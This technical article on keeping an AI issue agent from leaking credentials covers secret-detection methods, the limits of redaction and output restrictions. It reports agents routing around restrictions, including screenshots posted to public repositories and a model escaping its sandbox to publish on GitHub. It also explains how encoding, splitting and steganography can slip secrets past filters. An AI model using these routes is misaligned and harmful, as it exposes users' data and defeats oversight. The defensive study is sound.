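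Reviewing one draft at a time can also miss problems that emerge only across several posts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that approving single actions is no longer enough when a model works for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The issue agent's runs are short, but it may answer the same stranger many times, so a reviewer should be able to see its earlier comments to that person next to the new draft.

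### Posts that went another way

None of these checks helps if the agent can publish without them. In the PixelLeak case, coding agents that couldn't attach screenshots to pull requests put the screenshots in public repositories instead. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that Glow Labs had found the images in over 900 repositories.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The agent ran on the developer's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. The security team didn't notice, and the images were still online when Glow Labs got in touch.

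The workaround also spread. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations ran gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and at several large organisations the agent had found the tool. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. A filter on the pull request text would probably have detected nothing more suspicious than links to images.

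Glow Labs recommends that security teams configure coding agents so they can't work unattended. That would give someone a chance to object, but it relies on a busy developer noticing that a new repository is public. Giving agents a safe way to do the job would remove the reason for the workaround. GitHub's safe outputs include an operation for uploading files to the same repository and another for reporting a missing tool. It isn't clear whether agents would use these instead of improvising, and an agent on a developer's laptop may not have them.

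OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models, instructed to post its results only to Slack, got past its sandbox restrictions and posted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

### Only one component can publish

These cases suggest that only the publisher should be able to use a credential that can put material where strangers can read it. Giving the publishing job its own token is not enough, because other components may still have credentials that can publish.

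GitHub's specification has a similar formula for the agent, but it covers only permission to write to GitHub. The set P is larger and includes a key that can upload a software package, a cloud storage key that can make a folder public, and a developer's login that can create a repository. Many of these credentials never appear in a list of the agent's tools, because the agent finds them on the machine where it runs.

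For the issue agent, the maintainers would first check its container for saved git logins and SSH keys, then check every tool server that can write. They would also check what the agent's comments can trigger. A comment that mentions another bot may start that bot, which could have its own token and no buffer. By default, GitHub's cleaning leaves the first ten such mentions in a post unchanged, so the maintainers should set that number to zero if their version permits it, or have the publisher remove the mentions.

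Code changes are harder to separate than comments. The October specification describes a server that holds a GitHub token while working in a folder the agent can write to. An attacker could use the agent to plant misleading settings there and direct the server to the wrong folder. GitHub's countermeasures include first consulting a trusted list of folders and checking the destination repository before any upload. The issue agent only needs to comment, so its maintainers can avoid the problem by leaving code changes out of the permitted operations.

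The maintainers can test whether the agent can bypass the hold by trying, from inside its container, to post a harmless message through every service the container can reach. Each attempt should fail, including any that use credentials the maintainers didn't know were there. They have to repeat the test when somebody adds a tool, since a new tool often comes with a new token.

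## Finding secrets by pattern

The publishing job doesn't need to interpret a draft's text to refuse one that is too long or names the wrong issue. Finding a credential is harder because many harmless strings look just like keys. A filter can compare the draft with secrets it already has, match known key formats, measure how random a string looks, verify a checksum, query the issuing service or use a trained classifier. These methods make different mistakes, so a draft can pass one and fail another.

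### A draft to test

Suppose the maintainers haven't yet moved their credentials behind a proxy, and the issue agent writes this reply after a failed database login. The keys and their formats are made up.

```
This looks like the login fault in version 4.1.
My lookup failed with user=reports password=harbour-lantern-42
The model call after it used mdl_7Qx2VkN9sTbR4wYh8LcE3pZgJ6uA
Your log also shows pkg_T4mWz9BdQ1vKx7RfHs3YcN8jLe5G
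To use your own key, replace mdl_your_key_goes_here_in_config
Fixed in commit 9f3c71e8b04da6524b8e1d7069fa3c25e61b9d04
```

The database password and the first "mdl_" key belong to the project. The "pkg_" token belongs to the person who reported the bug and left it in a log by accident. The other two strings, a placeholder from the documentation and a git commit hash, are harmless. A good filter would stop all three credentials and ignore the harmless strings.

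### Comparing the draft with known secrets

The most precise method is to keep a list of the project's own credentials and search each draft for them. Here it catches the database password and the model key. It raises almost no false alarms unless a secret is also an ordinary word. It misses the reporter's token because the maintainers never had a copy. It can also miss a listed secret that the agent has encoded or reworded.

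GitHub Actions masks its logs this way. The program that runs a job receives the values of the job's secrets and replaces them with asterisks wherever they appear in the output. GitHub doesn't guarantee that this works, since a program can transform a value in many ways before printing it. GitHub also advises against storing structured data, such as a block of settings with several passwords in it, as one secret, because the masking mostly looks for the whole value and could leave a single password from the block visible. A job that creates a credential while it runs has to register the new value for masking. Masking covers only the log, so it wouldn't remove a password from the issue agent's comment.

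A filter that holds every secret is worth attacking. The maintainers can reduce the risk by giving it only the length and a hash of each secret. To look for a 32-character key in a 2,000-character draft, the filter hashes all 1,969 runs of 32 consecutive characters and compares the results with the stored hash.

Nobody can reverse a good hash, but a thief who steals one can test guesses against it. Guessing won't work on a long random key, but the password "harbour-lantern-42" is just two common words and a two-digit number. A list of 20,000 words gives only 40 billion such combinations, which a modern graphics card can test quickly. A keyed hash mixes a separate secret key into the calculation, so stolen hashes are useless without that key. However, an attacker who controls the running filter has both. It is safer to run the comparison in a component that already needs the secret. The credential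 proxy already holds the database password, so it could check each finished draft for that password and return only yes or no. The agent must not be able to call this check itself, or it could use the answers to test guesses.

Short fingerprints are a poor substitute. NoBoxDev's *Claude Code security best practices* describes a guard that checks the output of Claude Code's tools before it enters the conversation, using the first eight characters of each stored secret as a fingerprint. Its example is a key for the payments company Stripe that begins with "sk_live_", which is eight characters long, so every key that begins that way would have the same fingerprint. For the issue agent's database password, the fingerprint would be "harbour-", which reveals part of the password and also matches "harbour-side".

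### Formats and keywords

Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes them easier to find. A regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, can specify the prefix, the permitted characters and the length. For the fictitious model keys, the rule might be "mdl_" followed by 28 letters, digits or underscores. This rule catches the model key, and a similar rule for "pkg_" catches the reporter's token, even though the maintainers have never seen that token. The first rule also flags the placeholder, which has the right length, but neither rule finds the database password.

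A loose rule can match ordinary words. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) includes the rules used to remove personal data from its collection of Moltbook posts. The rule for API keys looks for "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens. As printed, it doesn't require "sk-" to start a word, so it would match most of "task-oriented-dialogue-systems".

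Passwords have no standard format, but a keyword rule can flag whatever follows a word such as "password". Brach and colleagues also used a keyword rule. A rule like theirs should catch the database password in the draft, but it might also flag "required" in "password: required", and it would miss "log in as reports with harbour-lantern-42".

### Measuring randomness

A filter can also look for strings that seem too random to be words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

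H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by its i-th distinct character. The database password has 18 characters. The letter r appears three times, a, n and the hyphen appear twice each, and nine others appear once. This gives

H = (3/18) log₂ 6 + 3 × (2/18) log₂ 9 + 9 × (1/18) log₂ 18 ≈ 0.43 + 1.06 + 2.08 = 3.57.

The model key and the reporter's token each have 32 characters with no repeats, so both score log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A truly random key of that length would usually repeat a few characters and score a little lower. The placeholder scores 3.80 and the commit identifier 3.97, so a threshold of 4 bits flags the key and the token but neither harmless string. It also misses the password.

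Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch the password, but it would also flag the placeholder and the commit identifier. It would even flag a file name like "crash-report-viewer-2.txt", which scores 3.75, higher than the password.

No Shannon entropy threshold reliably separates secrets from other strings, because the score depends on length and alphabet as well as randomness. A string of n characters cannot score more than log₂ n bits per character, so an eight-character password never exceeds 3, however well chosen. Hexadecimal keys, which some services issue, use only 16 symbols and cannot exceed 4. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the alphabet followed by the digits 0 to 5 scores 5, the maximum for a 32-character string.

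### Checksums and live checks

Some services calculate the last few characters of a key from the rest of it. GitHub's classic personal access tokens, for example, end in a six-character checksum. A filter can repeat the calculation and discard any candidate that doesn't match. With a 32-bit checksum, a random string would pass about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If "mdl_" keys had a checksum, the filter could dismiss the placeholder without contacting anybody. A correct checksum shows only that a key is well formed, since the service may have cancelled it. Ordinary passwords have no checksum, so a filter can't check them this way.

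A live check sends the candidate to the service that would have issued it. Acceptance shows that the credential works, but the service may also refuse a working credential. For example, a key that works only from the proxy's address would fail if the publishing job tried it from another address, and the filter might wrongly treat it as dead. The check also sends the string across the network, and testing the reporter's token would mean logging in with a credential that the maintainers have no permission to use.

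Before a comment is published, the maintainers don't need to know whether a key in it still works. Readers lose almost nothing when a dead key is removed, so the publishing job can treat every plausible key as live. Checking whether keys work is more useful to somebody who has found thousands of possible leaks and has to decide which to deal with first.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on labelled examples uses a string and its surrounding text to estimate whether the string is a secret. It can learn that a string after "password=" is probably a secret and that "your_key_goes_here" probably isn't, so it may well classify all five strings correctly. But nobody can predict exactly which secrets it will miss. A classifier trained on source code may do worse on conversational comments.

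A language model can do this too from written instructions, but text planted by an attacker can mislead it, as it can GitHub's threat-detection job. Scores for such detectors can be too high if a regular expression selects the candidates and the model judges only those, because the model's score then leaves out every secret the expression missed.

The table shows how the fixed rules handle the draft, assuming that both kinds of key have checksums.

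| String | Exact comparison | Prefix rule | Entropy above 4 bits | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Caught | Missed | Missed | Doesn't apply |
| Model key | Caught | Caught | Caught | Correct |
| Reporter's token | Missed | Caught | Caught | Correct |
| Placeholder | Ignored | False alarm | Ignored | Wrong, so discarded |
| Commit identifier | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Doesn't apply |

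Exact comparison and prefix rules together catch all three secrets, and the checksum removes the one false alarm. Catching the password depends on the maintainers already knowing it. If the reporter had pasted their own database password, only a keyword rule or a classifier could have caught it.

### Precision, recall and rare leaks

Recall is the share of real secrets that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Setu Kumar Basak and colleagues compared nine tools on secrets from code repositories in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023). GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75 per cent. Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, had the highest recall, at 88 per cent, but fewer than half of its alarms were real. The researchers blamed many of the false alarms on generic regular expressions and ineffective entropy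 calculations. The tools have changed since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Precision also depends on how common secrets are in the text. Suppose one post in 10,000 contains a credential, and a filter catches every leak but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless posts. In 10,000 posts there is one leak, and the filter flags about ten of the 9,999 harmless ones. Whoever reads the eleven alarms finds one leak, so precision is about 9 per cent. In general, if b is the share of posts that leak, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

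precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

For half of the alarms to be real, this filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent.

The same filter would have high precision on text where secrets are common. GitGuardian (2025) reports that 6.1 per cent of tickets in Jira, a workplace issue tracker, exposed credentials. At that rate, 10,000 tickets would produce 610 real alarms and about nine false ones, for a precision above 98 per cent. A vendor's precision figure is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform on an agent's comments.

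A filter with low precision can still create little work if the agent posts rarely. At twenty drafts a day, the issue agent would take 500 days to write 10,000 posts, and the filter would hold about ten harmless drafts in that time, or one every fifty days. The maintainers could accept ten times as many false alarms, one every five days, if that helped them catch more passwords. But a platform with a million posts a day would have about 100 real leaks and 1,000 false alarms daily, far too many for one person to read carefully.

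A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per string or per post. If a comment contains fifty strings and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, the comment has nearly a 5 per cent chance of being held. The difference can be large for bug reports, which are full of file names, version numbers and identifiers.

### What scans of Moltbook found

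*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) scanned 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents made on Moltbook over nine days. It found 572 matches for API-key patterns, from 101 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

A matched string may be a live key, but it could also be a placeholder, an example copied from a tutorial, something the model made up in the right format, or a real key that the service has since cancelled. The paper reports no test of whether any of the matched strings worked, and it warns that its keyword-based methods may count too many cases or too few. The 572 matches may also include repeats. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2 per cent of comments were exact duplicates of templates, so one string in a popular template could produce many matches. The 101 agents may belong to fewer than 101 operators, since the researchers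 also found signs that some operators ran large groups of accounts.

Brach and colleagues scanned roughly five times as many pieces of text from almost the same period and found about a twelfth as many API keys. In 2,663,967 text fields (titles, posts and comments) from twelve days, they masked 48 API keys, 140 passwords and seven seed phrases, which are lists of words that unlock cryptocurrency wallets.

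The different search rules are a more likely explanation for the gap between the two figures than the different datasets. Brach and colleagues looked for keys with the "sk-" prefix, so they would not have counted a GitHub token or an Amazon key. Zhang and colleagues don't list their patterns, so it is unclear how many more formats they covered and how many harmless strings they caught. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many usable credentials agents posted.

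There is better evidence that some leaks occurred. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) draws on about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over forty days. It documents leaked API keys and JSON web tokens, which many services accept as proof that somebody has logged in. According to the paper, this material stayed up because the platform's own quality filters didn't work.

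### Passwords in Claude Code's settings files

A larger number of leaks come from files that coding agents write. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. If the rule records the exact command, it includes any password in that command.

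Claude Code tells git to ignore this file, but only on the machine where it creates the file. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the instruction doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file already committed.

In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub. Of these, 1,122 (1.1 per cent) contained at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Cybernews reports a higher total of 2,539 secrets in files tied to Claude Code's settings. According to iTnews, that total also includes secrets from older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved chat transcripts.

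Apiiro's study is a useful test of scanners because the secrets are in the kind of text that agents write. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files, and TruffleHog, another widely used scanner, flagged 643. Both tools missed the same 215 files. Counted by file, recall was 50 per cent for gitleaks, 57 per cent for TruffleHog and 81 per cent for the two together. These figures leave out any secrets that Apiiro also missed, so true recall could be lower. The coverage doesn't report how many harmless files each tool flagged, so their precision can't be calculated from it.

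The scanners look mainly for provider prefixes and long random strings. Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, describes a password typed into a command as "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The issue agent's database password would be hard to find for the same reason.

Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a separate count by GitGuardian, which found 31,088 different credentials in copies of the file uploaded to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026. Of these, 5,343, or about 17 per cent, worked when GitGuardian detected them. Some of the rest may also have worked, since a check can fail even when the key is live.

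The files also leaked through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. In April 2026, the security company Lakera found 428 of them in npm packages, and 33 contained credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these credentials live, but iTnews reports only that Lakera found them.

Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that people must have created the exposed files manually and checked them in, because the program excludes the ones it creates. Infobae reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file. This suggests that agents' commits need scanning as carefully as their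 comments, though it doesn't establish that Claude chose to publish the file.

Thieves use scanners too. iTnews notes that Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, ran TruffleHog on its victims' files. A project that runs TruffleHog before publishing can find the secrets such a worm would find. The 215 files that both scanners missed would have been safer from that worm, but Apiiro found them with a different search, and a thief could do the same.

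### Blocking a push

Cherny recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide. GitHub's push protection scans code when a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it finds a recognised secret. According to GitHub's documentation, push protection covers only some of the formats that GitHub's wider scanner can detect, and it may not recognise older versions of a token. If the scan of a large push takes too long, GitHub can let the push through and scan it afterwards. Developers can also bypass a block by giving a reason, unless their organisation restricts this.

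The main weakness of pattern matching is that it misses secrets with no standard format. GitGuardian says that these generic secrets, such as passwords and database credentials, make up more than half of the leaks it detects, despite push protection. The company sells tools for finding them, so it has an interest in stressing this gap, but Apiiro's results also suggest that it exists.

A rule based on a file's name can block passwords in any format because it doesn't depend on recognising the file's contents. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows how a team can reject any push that adds the settings file. This rule checks only newly added files, so if the repository already tracks the file, a later push can add another password to it. GitLab also offers a check on the contents of each push.

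These controls protect code, whereas the issue agent publishes comments. GitHub's secret scanner can search issue comments, but it raises an alert only after the comment is public, so the maintainers need a filter in the publishing job. For an agent with three credentials, comparing each draft with their values takes little compute and catches the database password, which a search for familiar formats would miss.

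## What redaction misses: encoding, splitting, paraphrase and images

A filter that compares each draft with the project's credentials catches the database password only if the agent writes it exactly as stored. Someone who finds the password written backwards, split in two or in a screenshot can still log in. The filter checks for one or a few forms of the password, but a reader can recover it from any form they know how to reverse.

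### Reversible encoding

The simplest filters search for a secret's exact text, but ordinary software often changes that text. One common way of logging in to a web service joins the username and password with a colon and sends them in Base64, which rewrites any data using 64 letters, digits and symbols. If the issue agent pastes a failed request into a comment, it could publish the password in that form, which anyone can decode.

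Base64 replaces every three characters with four, so a secret's encoded form depends on how many characters come before it. The invented password "harbour-lantern-42" therefore has three possible encoded forms.

| Characters before the password | Encoded form |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 and so on | `aGFyYm91ci1sYW50ZXJuLTQy` |
| 1, 4, 7 and so on | `hhcmJvdXItbGFudGVybi00M` |
| 2, 5, 8 and so on | `oYXJib3VyLWxhbnRlcm4tND` |

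The table leaves out characters at either end that depend on the neighbouring text. If the username is "reports", eight characters come before the password ("reports" and the colon), so the request contains the third form. A filter that encodes the password on its own and searches for the result looks only for the first form, so it would miss the password here.

Some search tools can find a string even after it has been encoded in Base64. YARA-X, a program that searches files for patterns, has an option that works out three strings, one of which must appear in any Base64 text that contains the original, and searches for all three. VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, part of the program's manual, describes this option. In *Base64 modifier in YARA*, wxsBSD (2019) encoded a phrase with zero, one and two extra letters in front of it, and a single rule in the older YARA found all three versions.

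Decoding the draft before matching is usually better. The filter finds text that could be Base64, decodes it and runs its normal checks on the result. A prefix rule can then find the reporter's "pkg_" token, even though the maintainers never had a copy to encode. If other letters run straight into the encoded text, the filter has to try four starting points, because Base64 comes in blocks of four characters. It can also decode other common schemes and replace lookalike letters from other alphabets with the usual ones.

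A filter can check for only a finite list of encodings. GitHub's log masking, for example, covers only exact matches and common encodings such as Base64. Suppose a filter knows ten encodings and tries every sequence of up to three. That takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 decodings, and a secret encoded four times still gets past. Checking a fourth layer adds 10,000 more. Checking more layers doesn't help if the attacker invented a code and explained it to the agent in the planted text.

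Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, measured how well several detectors recognise attempts to steal credentials. Their score is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless request, so guessing would score 0.5. Searching for the secret as a string scored 0.73, and the best text-based method, which compares meanings, scored 0.90. Text detectors did worse under several encodings. A probe that read the model's internal activations scored 0.998, but the researchers warn that this was a controlled laboratory result. Maintainers who use a model through a company's API usually can't see its activations.

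For the issue agent, refusing encoded text is safer than trying to decode all of it. Replies to bug reports seldom need blocks of random-looking characters, so the publishing job can refuse any it can't verify. For example, it could allow a commit identifier only if that commit exists in the repository. The filter would still miss secrets encoded as ordinary words, because they don't look unusual.

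### Splitting over several posts

A filter that examines one draft at a time can miss a password split across comments. If the agent puts half of the password in each of two comments, neither comment matches the whole, and "harbour" on its own is an ordinary word. A limit of one comment per run doesn't prevent this, because a stranger can trigger several runs by opening several issues.

The maintainers can check each draft together with the agent's earlier posts and search for pieces of a secret as well as the whole. This works well for random tokens. A 36-character token contains 31 overlapping runs of six characters, and a random six-character string of letters and digits has about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of matching one of them. Searching for runs of three characters is much less practical, because a comment of 2,000 random characters would set off a false alarm about a quarter of the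 time. Pieces of three characters or fewer would therefore probably get through, and twelve three-character pieces make up the whole token.

The filter should keep one history for each secret, not for each person who writes to the agent, since an attacker can use several accounts. Even then, the filter can't join pieces of a secret if the agent has encoded them in a way the filter doesn't recognise.

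Chauhan and Revankar also tested slow leaks on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a credential. Searching for the secret as a string detected none of them. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, detected 12 per cent when it judged each turn separately, while a monitor that kept a running score across turns did far better. The researchers wrote the small test set themselves and call the results preliminary. Lan and colleagues' experiment with web requests also suggested that fragments are harder to recognise.

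### Tokens and facts

Describing a secret in ordinary words gets past any search for strings, but it works less well for random tokens, which are useless unless the reader can reproduce them exactly. If a model gets each character right 99 per cent of the time, it reproduces a 36-character token correctly in about 70 per cent of attempts (0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70). At 95 per cent per character, that falls to 16 per cent. An agent that can run code avoids these errors by encoding the token with a program.

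Passwords that people choose are easier to describe. The description "a word for a port, a word for a lamp and a two-digit number" leaves about 10,000 guesses if the reader can think of ten words for each object. Facts are even easier to describe. If the issue agent writes that a large hospital has had the same crash since Tuesday, it may have revealed a customer's identity without repeating any phrase from the crash report. It could reveal the name of an unannounced project or somebody's diagnosis in the same way.

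A model can leak a short secret number without describing it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them to protect it and asked for harmless things such as lists of numbers. The models tended to avoid the secret number, and a decoder trained on each model's output patterns could often identify the missing number. At best, it recovered every two-digit secret from two models and 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from one. For eight-digit secrets, it recovered at most 41 per cent of individual digits, against 10 per cent by chance. Two models leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more, and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

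A login code is therefore at more risk than a long token, though the study didn't test long tokens. Firmer instructions to keep the number secret made the number easier to recover from two of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping the number out of the context window therefore protects it better than a warning in the prompt.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect in stories. They gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without hinting at the word. The word never appeared, but a second model asked which of two stories went with a given word was right up to 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. With up to 20 guesses and no list of options, it named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials for Claude Opus 4.6. Models told to avoid every association tended to write conspicuously about something else, which also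 gave the secret away.

### What agents disclose in company

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) measured how readily agents disclose personal facts on a social platform. They simulated Moltbook with 124 communities and 2,533 agents, whose personas came from real introductions on the site. Each agent's prompt included an invented profile of its human owner, with about 97 details covering health, finance, employment and seven other subjects. The agents ran on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, and wrote 111,209 posts and replies over 25 simulated days. A judge model compared each post or reply with the profile of that agent's owner and flagged roughly 2,500 for disclosing something private.

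Nobody had planted instructions in this part of the study. General identity was the most common subject, with 1,496 flagged items, followed by employment with 921. Mental health appeared in 767.

Agents were more likely to disclose something after another agent had done so. Replies that followed a disclosure were themselves flagged 12.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for those that followed a harmless reply. This is an eightfold increase, as the paper's abstract states, although its introduction gives 5.1 times. Part of the increase may come from the topic rather than imitation. In the community for introductions, more than 16 per cent of items contained disclosures, while some technical communities were below 2 per cent. In a thread that invites personal details, agents would make one disclosure after another even if they ignored each other.

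The researchers also placed single agents in frozen copies of the platform. Most of these copies had added posts that made disclosure look normal. Across seven models, they did 7,000 runs, with and without an instruction to keep private information private. The instruction helped, but how much depended on the model. It reduced the number of leaking posts from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o and from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5.

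These results concern facts about people, not credentials. Priyanshu and colleagues call their counts an upper bound because the judge model can be wrong. They didn't run a redaction filter, so the study doesn't show how many disclosures a filter would miss. A filter could recognise a phone number by its format, but a disclosure like "my human is looking for a new job" has no fixed format to match.

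A checker can recognise paraphrased private facts only if it has access to those facts. The judge model in this study had the author's whole profile, but GitHub's threat-detection job may not have access to the private files behind a draft. The maintainers could give their checker the crash reports the agent read and ask it whether the draft reveals anything from them. The checker would then hold private data too, and planted text could mislead it. It might also miss a fact that only someone who knows the customer could infer. Keeping the facts out of the agent's context is more reliable than either kind of check.

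### Images and other media

A text filter can't read a password in a screenshot, or the billing records in the PixelLeak images, because an image file stores pixel colours rather than text. Audio and video raise the same problem.

The issue agent doesn't need to post images, so its publishing job can refuse all attachments. An agent that has to show a user interface change can take screenshots on a test system with invented data. If real images are unavoidable, the publisher can extract their text with optical character recognition and scan it like any other draft. It should check for approximate matches to known secrets, because one misread character defeats an exact match even though a person can still read the secret in the image. It should also scan file names and captions, and remove metadata such as a photograph's location.

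None of this finds data hidden in the colours of an image. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image has three colour values per pixel, and the eye can't see a change to the lowest bit of each value. That gives 3 million bits, enough for about 14,000 tokens of 214 bits. Saving the image again at lower quality destroys simple hiding schemes, but an attacker can design one that survives. It is safer to have the agent supply a few numbers and let trusted software draw the image from them, so that the agent never controls individual pixels.

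### Two proofs that filters have limits

Two theoretical papers show that pattern matching would miss some leaks however much it improved. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge what a text means. It treats a disguised version of a forbidden text as also forbidden if the recipient knows how to undo the disguise.

Their proof starts with a filter that permits some texts and forbids others. A reversible code can turn a forbidden comment that contains the password into a permitted one, such as "Updating to 4.2 should fix it". If the agent can apply any code it is given, it may have produced the permitted comment by encoding the password, and a recipient who knows the code can recover it. By the paper's definition, the filter must then forbid that comment too. The same argument applies to every permitted comment, so the filter has to forbid everything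 or permit everything.

The result assumes that the model can apply any reversible code and that the recipient may know a code the filter can't decode. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes, although tools for running programs prevent many of them. Their theorem also doesn't strictly cover a filter that checks the model's input as well as its output. Such a filter might detect the planted instructions that explain the code, but prompt injection is difficult to detect.

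In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a related result using time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. These puzzles are quick to create but take a fixed, long computation to solve. For any model, they show how to build a malicious version that hides such a puzzle in the random choices it makes when selecting words. No filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, can distinguish the malicious version's text from the original's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

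The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it relies on a model built for the purpose and a special definition of harm. A text counts as harmful if solving its hidden puzzle reveals something harmful, whether or not anyone could solve it in practice. That definition fits a leaked password badly, because the puzzle would be as hard for a thief without a shortcut as for the filter. The agent and the thief would need to share a key or some other advantage. The proof shows that undetectable harmful outputs can exist, but not that a commercial model answering bug reports produces them. Ball and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

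A filter can still be useful despite both proofs, which concern what the worst possible agent could hide, not how many real leaks a filter would catch. Accidental leaks usually aren't disguised, and an unsophisticated attacker may ask for the password directly, so exact comparison and a few common decodings have a good chance of catching both kinds of leak. A more careful attacker has to choose a code, get the agent to follow it without mistakes and find the result afterwards, and any of these steps can go wrong. The proofs do show that a draft can pass the filter and still leak a secret.

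### Restricting the output instead of searching it

The publisher can limit what the agent can express instead of searching for secrets. The limit of log₂ N bits for a choice among N web addresses also applies to text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which concerns the theft of a model's own parameters, adds the limits for each step to get a limit for the whole text.

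The table applies this rule to a 214-bit token, assuming an attacker controls every choice. An agent doing its job would therefore reveal much less.

| Format | Agent's choices | Most bits per issue | Issues needed to leak the token | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free comment, 2,000 characters | Any of 95 keyboard characters at each position | About 13,000 | 1 | Very little |
| Free comment, 280 characters | The same | About 1,800 | 1 | Long explanations and code samples |
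| Template with two blanks | One of 50 versions and one of 200 error codes | 13.3 | 17 | Any explanation that nobody wrote in advance |
| Menu | One of 15 replies, or silence | 4 | 54 | Answers to new kinds of fault |
| One reply | Reply or silence | 1 | 214 | Nearly all the detail |

A length cap does little to protect tokens, because 280 characters can hold several. It may do more against unintended hints. In Holtzman and West's tests, very short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, mainly because the models repeated the same few jokes. But length wasn't the only factor. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet only one of the five models tested leaked through them, perhaps because the rigid structure left fewer choices.

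Templates and menus give much stronger protection. Glukhov and colleagues describe templates with blanks, and the designer can check each template before the system goes live. Each blank also needs a fixed list of values, since a blank that accepts any text would allow free comments again. The same paper shows that even with only two permitted replies, an attacker can have the model reveal one bit per run and assemble the secret from many runs. Rate limits and short-lived tokens can make that impractical. At ten menu replies an hour, an attacker could learn at most 40 bits of a token that expires after an hour.

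Facts don't get the same protection. Whether a particular company appears in the crash database is a single bit, so the agent can reveal it just by replying or staying silent. The agent's reply time can also carry information, unless the publisher posts on a fixed schedule.

Another option is to have a second model, which has never seen the secret, rewrite each draft. This can remove signals hidden in word choice while keeping the comment readable. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) reports that rewriting cut hidden information to about 3 bits per kilobyte, with a measurable loss of quality on some tasks. At that rate, a 2,000-character comment would carry about 6 bits, and leaking the token would take 36 comments. But the 3-bit figure comes from particular hiding methods and isn't a limit like those in the table. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography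 With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), light rewriting left most of the hidden signals readable, and heavier rewriting damaged the content.

Rewriting is also the wrong defence against a secret that the draft states openly. The second model receives the password as part of the draft and may copy it along with the file names and error codes it needs to preserve. Private facts also survive, because rewriting is meant to keep the meaning. The second model should therefore run after the search for known secrets, not replace it.

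Labels on what the agent has read allow the maintainers to use different reply formats for different issues. An agent whose credentials are behind a proxy can write freely until it reads a private crash report. After that, the publisher can limit it to replies from the menu and send anything longer to a maintainer.

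## Monitoring and audit logs

Some drafts that contain a secret will pass every check. Monitoring is meant to catch these leaks before somebody uses the secret. It raises an alert, stops a run or cancels a credential while that can still limit the damage. An audit log can't stop a leak, but the maintainers need one to work out afterwards what the agent read and published, such as whether it copied one crash report or forty.

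A monitor only has to detect a few signals quickly and can discard everything that looks harmless, but an audit log has to keep ordinary events too, because nobody knows in advance which of them will matter.

### What to record at each boundary

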